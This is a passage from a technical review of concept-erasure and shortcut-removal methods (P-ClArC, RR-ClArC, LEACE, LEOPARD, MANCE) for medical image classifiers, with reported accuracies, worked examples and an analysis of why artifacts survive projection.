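These results also undermine a common test of whether a model uses a concept, in which researchers remove the concept and treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model relied on it. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy even though they did not rely on the concept. A developer who sees a medical model's accuracy fall after a correction could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had used a shortcut.

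The proof covers frozen activations and classifiers with the widest margin. The experiments relaxed these assumptions, but they used text and, in most cases, many rounds of INLP. P-ClArC projects only once per artifact, so it does not carry the same risk of gradually deleting everything. But its original version uses the weights of an SVM, and one projection is enough to cause mixing. Kumar and colleagues suspect that any method based on such classifiers can fail in similar ways, though they prove this only for INLP and for adversarial training, in which a network learns activations that a second classifier cannot use to detect the concept.

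### Features that artifact and disease share

If the network represents an artifact and a disease in overlapping directions, removing the artifact's direction also removes some information about the disease, even when the direction is estimated perfectly. Suppose the artifact's effect is (2, 0), as before, but the disease's effect is (1.2, 1.6), which also has length 2. Projecting out the artifact's exact direction deletes the disease's effect on the first neuron and leaves (0, 1.6). With the same noise as before, the best attainable AUROC on clean images falls from 0.921 to 0.871.

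Overlap between concept directions is hard to avoid because a layer with m neurons can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other, and networks often represent more concepts than that. Directions can also overlap because the concepts look similar. Pahde and colleagues give an example from melanoma detection, where the network's representation of suspicious colours in a lesion may overlap with that of natural skin tone.

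Bareeva and colleagues measured this overlap using the directions they estimated from pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same patient, so differences in disease rate cannot explain the results. Among clean photographs, those with pale skin or white patches scored especially high along the ResNet18's direction for light reflections, so the variation along this direction came partly from the skin itself. Such features may matter for the diagnosis, and a projection would suppress them along with the reflections. The directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers each also overlapped with the average directions of several diagnostic classes.

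The overlap was stronger in a test with computer-generated birds. The researchers put a green box in a third of the training images of bird class A and relabelled those images as class B. In the trained ResNet18, class B birds scored high along the box's direction even in images without a box. The network had apparently learned to represent the box partly through features of class B birds. Removing the direction pushed box-free images of class B towards class A. A shortcut may therefore create some of the overlap that makes the shortcut difficult to remove.

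They also trained an EfficientNet-B0 on ten classes of birds, with up to ten background objects added to half the images of one class. They calculated the cosine between each object's direction and the average direction of each class. Two random directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons would have a cosine close to zero, but 36 of these 100 cosines had an absolute value above 0.5, and the largest was 0.90. At a cosine of 0.90, projecting out the object's direction leaves only 44% of the length of the class direction. The objects' directions also overlapped with those of classes whose images never contained the objects, so removing an object's direction could affect predictions for those birds too.

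Even pairs do not isolate an artifact perfectly, because a pasted object can hide something. The green box covered the beak in some pictures, so part of the measured change came from hiding the beak. Bareeva and colleagues averaged over many pairs to limit this effect, but averaging would not remove it if the object usually covered the same part of the image, for example if a band-aid always lay across the edge of a lesion.

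### Concepts that are clinical evidence

A pacemaker or chest tube can carry information about disease even if the network represents it separately from everything else. Researchers disagree about how to treat such objects. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2023) uses the pacemaker as an example of a spurious feature that a heart disease classifier might use instead of real signs of disease. *PRISM* (2025) points out that a pacemaker can be a treatment for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. When its image generator edited X-rays to remove cardiomegaly, the pacemaker disappeared too, while other devices, such as tubes and heart-monitoring stickers, remained. When the generator instead removed pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, the pacemaker stayed. The generator had therefore linked pacemakers specifically to cardiomegaly.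 This link reflects an association in its training data and does not establish whether a diagnostic model should use it.

A treatment visible in an X-ray can be strong evidence of disease. In the New Zealand X-rays, He and colleagues report a chest tube in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung and in 170 of the 16,041 others. Seeing a tube therefore multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 37. A classifier that used only the presence of a tube would reach an AUROC of 0.69. Any correction that makes a model ignore the tube loses this information, however accurate the direction is.

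Whether the tube's information should be removed depends on the model's purpose. The remaining 1,943 patients with a collapsed lung, 61% of the total, had no tube. If the model is meant to alert doctors to cases they have not yet treated, these patients matter most. A model that relies on tubes would treat the absence of one as evidence that the lung is healthy, so losing the tube's information is an intended effect of the correction. If the model is meant to search an archive for everyone who has had a collapsed lung, the tube is useful evidence and there is no reason to remove that information.

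A similar question arises for patients' sex and age, since some diseases are more common in one group. Parikh and colleagues give breast cancer as an extreme example, because few men develop it. A model that ignores sex may still predict breast cancer more often in women, because more of them have signs of it. It could not do so if its activations contained no information about sex.

Removing all information about a characteristic has an unavoidable cost when disease rates differ. If a classifier raises alarms equally often in two groups, its error rates e₀ and e₁ in those groups must satisfy

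e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₁ − p₀|.

For chest tubes, the error rates in the two groups must sum to at least 0.77. A classifier that raised an alarm for 11% of patients in both groups could be right about everyone without a tube, since 11% of them have a collapsed lung. But it would be wrong about at least 77% of those with a tube, since 88% of them have one. This bound assumes that the activations are fully independent of the tube. Linear guardedness is a weaker condition because it only makes a linear head's average scores equal across the groups, but it pushes the head toward the same kind of error.

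Parikh and colleagues used CheXpert to train networks to detect either cardiomegaly or fluid in the lungs while hiding the patient's sex. They first removed half of the women with the disease from the data, which widened the difference in disease rates between the sexes. Hiding sex lowered the AUROC for each disease by only 0.01 and narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. But the share of positive predictions that were correct differed more between the sexes, by 16 and 17 percentage points instead of 8 and 9. Accuracy may have fallen so little because the removal was incomplete, as other classifiers could still detect sex with an AUROC of 0.62 or more. On Dutch, a tabular dataset, they removed the information more completely, and the AUROC for the main task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. It fell only to 0.89 when they made the groups alike within each outcome, which allows the overall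 rates to differ.

### When is the loss an error?

A successful correction can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary hospital images. If a model used chest tubes to find collapsed lungs and now ignores them, it should become less accurate on images in which tubes still predict the disease.

Testing the model separately on patients with a tube and patients without one shows more clearly whether the correction removed information about disease. Within either group, the presence of a tube cannot help distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones. If the model gets worse at distinguishing them after the correction, the correction has removed other information, such as information about the appearance of the lung. In the worked example, AUROC among patients without a ruler fell from 0.921 to 0.897, so the correction removed information other than the presence of a ruler.

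A correction can also be wrong without changing the ranking of patients within either group. If the model starts to score patients with a ruler lower than equally ill patients without one, it has a new bias. This happened to the frozen head in the worked example, and it is an error whatever the model's purpose.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the groups of images used to estimate the direction had different disease rates, the developer can estimate it again from balanced groups. If the network represents the artifact and the disease in overlapping directions, removing even the correct direction will remove some disease information at that layer. The developer then has to choose between making a less complete correction, working at another layer, or using a method that does not delete the whole direction. If the concept is itself clinical evidence, someone who knows how doctors will use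 the model has to decide, before anyone estimates a direction, whether the model may rely on that concept.

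## How much diagnostic accuracy has been lost in experiments?

Measured losses range from nothing to more than three quarters of a network's accuracy. The largest losses occurred when researchers projected out a direction and did not retrain the head. Most of the evidence comes from planted artifacts, which researchers add to images so that they can test a network on the same images with and without the artifact. Fewer studies have removed natural artifacts or patient characteristics, and in those the loss depended heavily on how closely the removed concept was associated with the disease.

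### Brightened X-rays and hidden messages

Dreyer and colleagues compared four corrections on the hand X-rays and lesion photographs described earlier. They brightened 20% of the X-rays in the 92-to-137-month age band. They hid the text message in 8% of the melanoma photographs for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 and in 12.5% for ResNet-18, because the networks differed in how readily they learned to use it. They did not alter images from any other class.

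After the networks had learned the shortcuts, the researchers trained them for ten more epochs (passes through the data), either with a correction or, as a baseline, without one. They applied P-ClArC to the baseline network after this training. All three ClArC methods used pattern directions, and the researchers chose the penalty weights on separate validation images. Each table cell shows percentage accuracy on clean test images, then on test images that all contain the artifact.

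| Network and images | Uncorrected | Input gradient | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, hands | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| ResNet-18, hands | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hands | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| VGG-16, lesions | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
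| ResNet-18, lesions | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, lesions | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

With VGG-16 on the hand X-rays, P-ClArC recovered almost all of the accuracy lost to the artifact without lowering accuracy on clean images. It also worked well with ResNet-18, but with EfficientNet-B0 it lowered accuracy on both test sets. On the lesion photographs, ResNet-18 lost 21 points on clean images and gained 3 points on images with the hidden message. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. Ordinary moles make up about half of ISIC2019, so labeling every lesion a mole would have been more accurate.

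RR-ClArC gave the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all six comparisons. Dreyer and colleagues describe its effect on clean accuracy as not significant, but this understates the loss on the lesion photographs. EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy on them, and the standard errors of the two accuracies are only 0.7 and 0.8 points. Those standard errors reflect only the size of the test set, not the variation between training runs, so a repeat of the experiment could differ by more.

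When the masks covered the whole image, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy by at most 5.3 points on the brightened X-rays and by 4.3 to 7.9 points on the lesion images with a hidden message. It lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.1 points.

Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how common the artifact is. Suppose that a share q of future images contains the artifact, equally often in every class. The overall accuracy is then

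(1 − q) × (clean accuracy) + q × (accuracy with the artifact).

A correction that loses L points on clean images and gains G points on images with the artifact therefore raises overall accuracy only if

q > L / (L + G).

For ResNet-18 on the lesion photographs, RR-ClArC loses 3.3 points of accuracy on images without the artifact and gains 14.4 on images with it, so it improves overall accuracy once about 19% of images contain the artifact. P-ClArC would need 87%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is worse than other errors.

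### Why the network matters so much

Entanglement alone is unlikely to explain why EfficientNet-B0's accuracy collapsed on the lesion photographs. RR-ClArC used the same kind of direction and reduced the average slope along it by 98%, yet the network still classified 78.7% of clean lesions correctly, so most of the information needed for the diagnosis must have been in other directions. Accuracy was 59 points lower with P-ClArC, probably mainly because the frozen head had never been trained on edited activations.

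With a linear head, the damage to clean images depends on both how strongly the head relies on the direction and how widely clean images vary along it. Reliance alone is a poor predictor of the damage. On the hand X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 relied on the direction least of the three networks before correction, as measured by average slope, but it was the only one that P-ClArC harmed. This comparison is rough because activations in different networks have different scales.

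The design of the head may also contribute. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 average each feature over the whole grid before their final layer, so an edit based on each feature's highest value could shift those averages too far. VGG-16 takes the highest value in each small area of the grid, which is closer to how the researchers estimated the direction.

Results on everyday photographs show that this explanation is incomplete. When Dreyer and colleagues projected out the timestamp on ImageNet, clean accuracy changed by less than half a point in all three networks, including EfficientNet-B0. In a dataset of celebrity portraits, people wearing collars are rarely blond, and the networks had learned this association. Projecting out the collar direction hardly affected two of the networks, but it reduced the clean accuracy of VGG-16, which had tolerated projection best on the medical images, from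 93.7% to 56.6%. Developers therefore cannot assume that a network that tolerated one projection will tolerate another.

### Circles, timestamps and heart recordings

Pahde and colleagues tested most of these methods on other networks and more kinds of medical data. They again planted each artifact in a single class:

- the black circle described earlier, in 20% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019;
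- a timestamp in 10% of the images showing disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract;
- extra brightness in 10% of the CheXpert X-rays showing an enlarged heart;
- static noise in 50% of the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, in PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms.

The table gives the percent accuracy for the three image collections, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact. A dash marks the brightness tests, where the researchers did not use the input-gradient penalty.

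| Network and images | Uncorrected | Input gradient | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, lesions | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 | 42 / 58 | 82 / 64 |
| VGG16, digestive tract | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 | 78 / 88 | 96 / 95 |
| VGG16, chest X-rays | 83 / 53 | – | 77 / 78 | 83 / 82 |
| ResNet50, lesions | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 | 82 / 59 | 86 / 76 |
| ResNet50, digestive tract | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 96 |
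| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 81 / 44 | – | 72 / 76 | 82 / 79 |
| Vision Transformer, lesions | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 |
| Vision Transformer, digestive tract | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Vision Transformer, chest X-rays | 80 / 25 | – | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 43 points in all six tests on VGG16 and ResNet50. Its losses on ResNet50 were 5, 14 and 9 points, which contradicts the paper's summary that all methods maintained high accuracy on clean images with that model. The summary is accurate for RR-ClArC, which lost at most one point. The appendix acknowledges a drastic drop with VGG16 and attributes it to collateral damage. It also notes that a model cannot learn other ways of recognising disease without further training after the edit.

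VGG16's loss of 43 points on lesions is surprising, because the same type of network lost only 1.1 points with P-ClArC when Dreyer and colleagues tested it on the same collection. The difference may be due to the artifact, which was a planted circle in one study and a hidden message in the other. Some ordinary lesion photographs already have a dark circular border. When Pahde and colleagues ranked supposedly clean photographs by their score along the circle's direction, they found natural artifacts resembling the planted one near the top. Clean photographs are unlikely to vary as much along the direction of a hidden message. The two studies also differed in other settings, so this explanation is uncertain.

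After P-ClArC, VGG16 classified 58% of lesions correctly with the circle and 42% without it. The two accuracies would have been equal if the direction had captured the circle's whole effect, so the circle still influenced the predictions. The correction had damaged other information without fully removing the circle's effect. The images of the digestive tract show a similar gap, of 10 points for VGG16 and 9 for ResNet50.

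On VGG16, the input-gradient penalty was the best method for the circle and the timestamp, both of which have clear outlines. The results in the table used exact masks of the artifact, but masks generated automatically from concept heatmaps worked nearly as well. On lesions with the circle, VGG16 reached 70% to 73% accuracy with automatic masks and 73% with exact ones. ResNet50 gained less from the penalty, reaching 51% with exact masks and about 44% with automatic ones.

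The Vision Transformer lost no clean accuracy under P-ClArC or RR-ClArC, but neither method corrected it much. RR-ClArC reduced the average slope along the artifact's direction to 0.00, yet accuracy on lesions with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. Unchanged clean accuracy can therefore mean either that the correction was precise or that it had almost no effect.

All methods kept accuracy at 96% on clean heart recordings. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC raised accuracy on recordings with the planted noise from 94% to 96%. The improvement was larger for hypertrophy, but this is only one of 23 conditions in the collection. Before correction, the noise caused the network to wrongly report hypertrophy in 43% of recordings without the condition. This false-alarm rate fell to 32% with the input-gradient penalty, 9% with RR-ClArC and 2% with P-ClArC, the simplest method.

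### Chest tubes in a foundation model

The clearest recent evidence on natural artifacts comes from foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images for general use. Developers often leave the model unchanged and train a small head on its activations for each diagnosis. In the studies below, the researchers edited the activations and then trained a new head, so their results do not include the mismatch that can arise when a head trained on the original activations is used on edited ones.

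He and colleagues used LEACE to remove chest-tube status from the activations of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for X-rays, on the New Zealand collection. They kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test data. A new linear head then detected a collapsed lung with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.907 before the edit. The AUROC of a small nonlinear head fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. LEACE therefore left most of the information about the lung in the activations, but largely in a form that a linear head could not use.

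Part of the linear head's loss of accuracy was inevitable, because tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. Comparisons in which only one of the two patients had a tube accounted for 73% of the total loss. The edit greatly lowered the linear head's collapsed-lung scores for treated patients, who had both a collapsed lung and a tube. The AUROC for distinguishing them from patients with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614.

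Removing the tube's direction also lowered the AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung even among patients without tubes, from 0.886 to 0.808. When the researchers instead removed the direction separately within the groups with and without a collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.854 among patients without tubes and 0.865 overall.

He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity portraits, where most associations were weak. The loss from comparisons between people who differed in the removed attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014 across four foundation models, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The corresponding loss for chest tubes was 0.128. The difference in task rates between the groups with and without the removed attribute, p₁ − p₀, had an average absolute value of 0.23 for the strongest portrait pairs and was 0.77 for chest tubes.

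A developer can estimate this loss before making the edit. The researchers' formula, which uses the original activations, predicted a loss of 0.146 for chest tubes, slightly more than the measured 0.128. The formula applies to linear heads and greatly overestimates the loss for nonlinear ones.

### Sex, race, age, hospital and scanner

Removing information about patient characteristics has lowered diagnostic accuracy much less than removing information about chest tubes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from the activations of two foundation models. They sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert and trained new heads on its 14 labels. The average AUROC on the test patients fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model, and by about 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

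These small losses were measured after incomplete removal. A nonlinear classifier could still detect sex in RAD-DINO's edited activations with an AUROC of 0.994. The researchers also fitted the edit on all patients, including those in the test set, so the experiment does not show how well the edit would work on new patients. Parikh and colleagues found a similarly small loss when they trained networks to hide sex, but sex remained partly detectable there too.

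In pathology, the unwanted information often comes from the hospital that prepared a tissue slide or the scanner that photographed it. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) examined slides of stomach tissue from several hospitals and subtracted each hospital's average activations from those of its slides. This makes the hospital averages equal, as linear guardedness requires. A classifier that compared each slide with the 15 most similar ones identified its hospital 91.0% of the time before the edit and 70.9% afterwards. Always guessing the most common hospital would have been right 52% of the time.

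Two stronger methods also adjusted the variances and correlations of the features. They reduced the hospital classifier's accuracy to 58.7% and 57.0% but did not improve diagnosis. With one of the slide classifiers, the diagnostic score was 0.8274 after subtracting the averages and 0.8144 and 0.8248 with the stronger methods. Unlike a projection, subtracting averages requires the developer to know which hospital each new slide comes from and to have enough slides from that hospital to calculate an average.

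Making a model less sensitive to scanners can improve its predictions. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that researchers tested five foundation models, training an additional projection to make the activations more consistent across scanners. This reduced the variation between scanners for each model and improved the prediction of EGFR, a marker used in choosing cancer treatment. The training produced new features instead of deleting a fixed direction, so the result does not show that deleting a direction would have the same benefit.

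### What the averages hide about patients

Experiments with planted artifacts do not show how often a clinic would encounter the artifact or which patients it would affect. Natural artifacts come from real patients, but the experiments tested models on stored images and did not track patient outcomes. A 5.5-point fall in accuracy on ISIC2019 therefore cannot be converted into a number of missed melanomas. Accuracy over eight lesion types also weights confusing two harmless types the same as missing a cancer.

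A small average loss can accompany larger changes for particular groups. Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model labels patients who have a disease as having no finding. Before the edit, BiomedCLIP's rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. After the edit, the gap was 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap narrowed less, from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 or over, BiomedCLIP's rate went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it.

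A narrower gap could mean that the model missed fewer diagnoses in young patients, or that it missed more in the comparison group.

AUROC can miss such differences because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Doctors act on a threshold, and the same threshold can produce different error rates in two groups even if the model ranks patients equally well in both. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection. None had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false-positive rates, and 54 had one on CheXpert, another chest X-ray collection.

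## Why can an artifact survive the removal of its direction?

Removing an artifact's direction can reduce the model's accuracy while the artifact still determines some predictions. A projection removes one direction, usually at one layer, but the artifact may affect other directions and layers too. The model may also get the same clue from a different artifact.

### A planted green box

Bareeva and colleagues tested a projection on the computer-generated birds described earlier, where the networks had learned to answer class B when a picture of a class A bird contained a green box. They estimated the pattern direction from pairs of pictures with and without the box, projected it out after the last convolutional layer and left the head frozen. The table gives percentages before and after the projection, with the share of heatmap relevance on the box in the last column.

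| Network | Accuracy without box | Accuracy with box | Relevance on box |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.8 → 59.9 | 27.3 → 0.0 | 22.7 → 11.8 |
| ResNet18 | 98.8 → 40.1 | 12.1 → 100.0 | 28.6 → 17.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 → 91.6 | 6.1 → 3.0 | 37.0 → 24.8 |

The accuracies for VGG16 and ResNet18 are misleading. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and the percentages imply that 33 of the class A birds had a box. After the projection, VGG16 correctly classified 100 of the 167 birds without a box and none of the 33 with one, the same result as calling every bird class B. ResNet18's figures fit a network that calls every bird class A, so its perfect score on pictures with the box does not indicate success. In VGG16, the share of relevance on the box fell by about half, to 11.8%. This suggests that the box still affected the calculation, but the evidence is weak because a heatmap rarely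 gives any object a share of exactly zero.

EfficientNet-B0 provides better evidence because it still worked after the projection. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it recognised 53 of the 67 class A birds without a box but only one of the 33 with a box, so the box still determined the answer almost every time. A poor estimate of the direction probably doesn't explain this, because the estimate's average alignment with the box's measured effect was 0.86, the highest of the three networks. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to stop a model from using an artifact.

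### Several directions behind one average

A pattern direction is an average, and an artifact may not have the same effect in every image. Suppose that a ruler along the left edge of a photograph shifts two neurons by (2, 0), and a ruler along the bottom edge shifts them by (0, 2). If both positions are equally common, the average shift is (1, 1). Projecting this direction out changes the two shifts to

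(2, 0) → (1, −1) and (0, 2) → (−1, 1).

Each ruler still shifts its image's activations by 1.41 units, 71% of the original distance. The two remaining shifts average to zero, so the edited activations meet the condition for linear guardedness, and no test that compares group averages will detect the shifts. Before the edit, a frozen head that outputs the first neuron's value responded only to rulers on the left. It now outputs 1 for a ruler on the left and −1 for a ruler at the bottom, so the edit has made it respond to rulers that previously had no effect on it.

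The green box was an easy case because it always had the same colour and position relative to the bird. Even so, the alignment on VGG16 was only 0.78, and a change with that alignment keeps 63% of its length after the projection. Some of the mismatch may come from the box hiding parts of the bird. Real band-aids vary in colour, size and position, and their alignment on the same type of network was 0.59, so 81% of the length remains.

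A developer who knows that there are two kinds of ruler can estimate a direction for each and project out both. But the label "ruler" covers both kinds, so someone has to notice the difference first.

### An artifact that leaves the average unchanged

In the ruler example, the artifact shifted the average activations before the correction, but an artifact can also change individual activations without shifting their average. For example, a neuron might compare the brightness at the edge of a photograph with the usual brightness there. A white ruler would raise its activation from 0 to 2, and a black ruler would lower it from 0 to -2. If white and black rulers are equally common, the average activation is 0 for photographs with rulers, the same as for photographs without them.

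The pattern direction is the difference between these averages, so it is zero. Linear guardedness already holds, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. A real sample would contain slightly more rulers of one colour, so the difference would not be exactly zero. A developer who scaled this small difference to length 1 and projected it out would delete a direction determined largely by chance.

A linear classifier with output wa + b cannot learn to detect the ruler from this neuron's activation a. Its output is b + 2w for a white ruler and b − 2w for a black one, which averages to b, the same as for a photograph without a ruler. Suppose that half of the photographs contain a ruler, the label is 1 for these and 0 for the rest, and b is ½. The average squared error is then

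¼ + 2w²,

which is lowest when w is zero. Training therefore leads to a constant guess.

Linear guardedness doesn't prevent somebody from setting a threshold of 1 by hand, which would catch all the white rulers and classify 75% of the photographs correctly. The guarantee covers the convex losses used in training, and a count of errors is not convex. A diagnostic head with a nonzero weight on this neuron also still gives different outputs for a white ruler, a black ruler and no ruler, although its average output is the same for photographs with and without a ruler.

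A nonlinear head can detect every ruler. Two hidden neurons are enough, one that computes ReLU(a) and another that computes ReLU(−a). Their sum is the absolute value of a:

ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|.

This sum is 2 for every photograph with a ruler and 0 for the rest. VGG16 has hidden layers between its last convolutional layer and its output, so its head can calculate such a sum. If the head has learned that rulers indicate melanoma, LEACE leaves that shortcut intact. A TCAV score would not reveal the problem either, even if the developer knew the right direction. The slope of |a| is +1 for white rulers and −1 for black ones, so the score would be a neutral 0.5.

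Trained networks contain information of this kind, which is why Askari and Golnari's nonlinear classifier could still detect patients' sex after LEACE. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured the same effect in 13 language models after removing three concepts, including the gender of a person described in a text. After LEACE, a newly trained small network was still 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate at detecting the concept than always guessing the most common answer. When linear methods were used to remove attributes of faces from the activations of CLIP, a general image model, the remaining margin was 4 to 7 points.

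### Erasers for nonlinear traces

In the ruler example, the neuron's average is the same in both groups, but its variance is 4 among photographs with a ruler and 0 among the rest. To remove such differences, Avitan and colleagues added a step to LEACE that deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. This cut the remaining detectability in the language models by about half, to 9 points.

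An artifact can survive even when both groups have the same average and variance. Suppose that three quarters of the photographs without a ruler have an activation of 0, an eighth have +4, and an eighth have −4. Their average is 0 and their variance is 4, the same as for photographs with a ruler. The absolute value still identifies every photograph with a ruler, because it is 2 for those photographs and 0 or 4 for the rest. To rule out all such cases, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of activations the same in both groups.

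Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose a method called LEOPARD that aims for this. It measures the difference between two distributions by the similarity of their members. The similarity of two activation vectors a and b is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The parameter σ determines what counts as distant. If r and r′ are random images with the artifact, and c and c′ random images without it, the squared difference between the groups is

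D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(c, c′)] − 2E[k(r, c)].

D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the white and black rulers, with σ = 2, two photographs with a ruler have an average similarity of 0.568, two without have a similarity of 1, and a mixed pair has a similarity of 0.607. This gives D = 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, even though the two groups of photographs have the same average.

LEOPARD then searches for a projection that makes D small. The developer chooses how many directions to keep, and gradient descent adjusts them while a penalty keeps them nearly perpendicular. A final step replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. A small D does not guarantee exactly equal averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also describe a version that applies a form of LEACE first.

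In tests on word vectors, short biographies and tweets, LEOPARD removed gender and race from the representations more thoroughly than earlier nonlinear methods, but classifiers trained on the result were moderately less accurate. Keeping fewer directions removes more of the concept and more of everything else, so no number of directions is best for every purpose. LEOPARD is still a projection, so it can remove a nonlinear trace only by deleting the directions that contain it. In the ruler example, it would have to delete the neuron entirely, along with any information the neuron carried about the lesion.

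Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues published in 2025, changes the activations nonlinearly instead. It trains an encoder, a small network that transforms the activations, to make them as statistically independent of the concept as possible while keeping information needed for a chosen task. It then adjusts the result and repeats the process. Avitan and colleagues point out that the output may have a different number of entries from the original activations. A frozen head could not use such an output, so a developer correcting a diagnostic model would have to train a new one.

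### The price of stronger erasure

Avitan and colleagues compared Obliviator with their own method, MANCE, on the CLIP activations of celebrity portraits. They removed each of 40 attributes in turn and measured the damage as the average drop in accuracy on five other attributes. They then counted how many attributes each method could remove with at most 1 or 3 percentage points of damage.

Obliviator stayed within the limits for 15 and 29 attributes when the five other attributes were nearly unrelated to the removed one, but for only 2 and 15 when they were the five most closely related. When "male" was removed, for example, the related attributes included wearing lipstick, whose correlation with "male" is about 0.80 in absolute value. Where Obliviator stayed within the limits, it removed the attribute almost completely, so its main weakness was the damage to other information.

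MANCE did better, with 39 and 40 attributes in the unrelated case and 19 and 34 in the related one. It repeatedly trains a small network to detect the concept, then shifts each image's activations to make detection harder, but only along directions in which similar unedited images also vary. In the language models, a version without this restriction left more of the concept and exceeded the damage limits more often. The comparison with Obliviator used only 300 test images per attribute. The researchers also chose the best stopping point for each iterative method on those same images, which makes all such methods look better than they would on new data.

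The earlier bound on error rates for chest tubes has a counterpart for the AUROC. If an eraser made the activations fully independent of the tube, any head would have to give patients with and without a tube the same distribution of scores, although 88% of those with a tube have a collapsed lung and only 11% of those without one do. Even if the head ranked patients perfectly within each group, the sick patients with a tube would fill the top 88% of their group's scores, and the healthy patients without one would fill the bottom 89% of theirs. These ranges overlap so much that a sick patient with a tube would score higher than a healthy patient without one in only 62% of pairs. Given the number of patients of each kind in the collection, the overall AUROC could be at most 0.85.

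After LEACE, the small nonlinear head that He and colleagues trained on this collection still had an AUROC of 0.897. It could exceed the limit only because the activations still contained information about the tube. Complete erasure would therefore have made the head less accurate, mostly for patients who already had a tube.

### Copies at other positions

A convolutional layer's activations form a grid, so an artifact can leave traces at many positions. It can also do so in a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. The transformer also has an extra class token, from which it usually makes the prediction. In every block, each token can take in information from all the others.

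An edit to the class token alone may therefore not last. Suppose that the patch tokens of an image with a ruler have an average score of 2 along the ruler direction, and that each block adds half of this average to the class token's score. If a developer sets the class token's score to 0 after the sixth block, the seventh block raises it to 1. To prevent this, the developer has to edit the patch tokens too, or edit the class token after the last block.

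A similar mistake is possible in a convolutional network. Many such networks average the grid into a single vector just before the output, and an edit to that vector covers everything the output depends on. But at an earlier layer, a pooled vector is only a summary made by the developer. The network passes the whole grid to the next layer, so the edit has to be made at every position. A single direction may not work for all of them, because positions under a ruler and positions beside it can carry different traces of the ruler.

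In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured how far such traces spread. They used two collections of composite pictures in which the surroundings are a shortcut. In the Waterbirds training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear on a water background and 95% of landbirds on a land background. In UrbanCars, the background and an added object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each collection, then made a copy of each picture with the misleading cue removed or replaced.

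They ran both versions through the network. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's position from the cue-free copy, put them into the run on the original picture, and let the network finish. If the network's score for its chosen class is 5 with the cue and 3 without it, and the swap lowers the score to 3.2, then the swap has undone

(5 − 3.2) / (5 − 3) = 90%

of the cue's effect. If the same swap at a later layer lowers the score only to 4.8, it has undone 10%. Wang and Lu call the cue locked in from the point where the swap undoes no more than 20% of the effect for three layers in a row.

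This happened in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and the collection, and typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most of these cases, the difference between the two runs had spread beyond the cue's position before the swap stopped working. For 83% to 91% of the pictures whose cue became locked in, correction worked best at a layer before that point.

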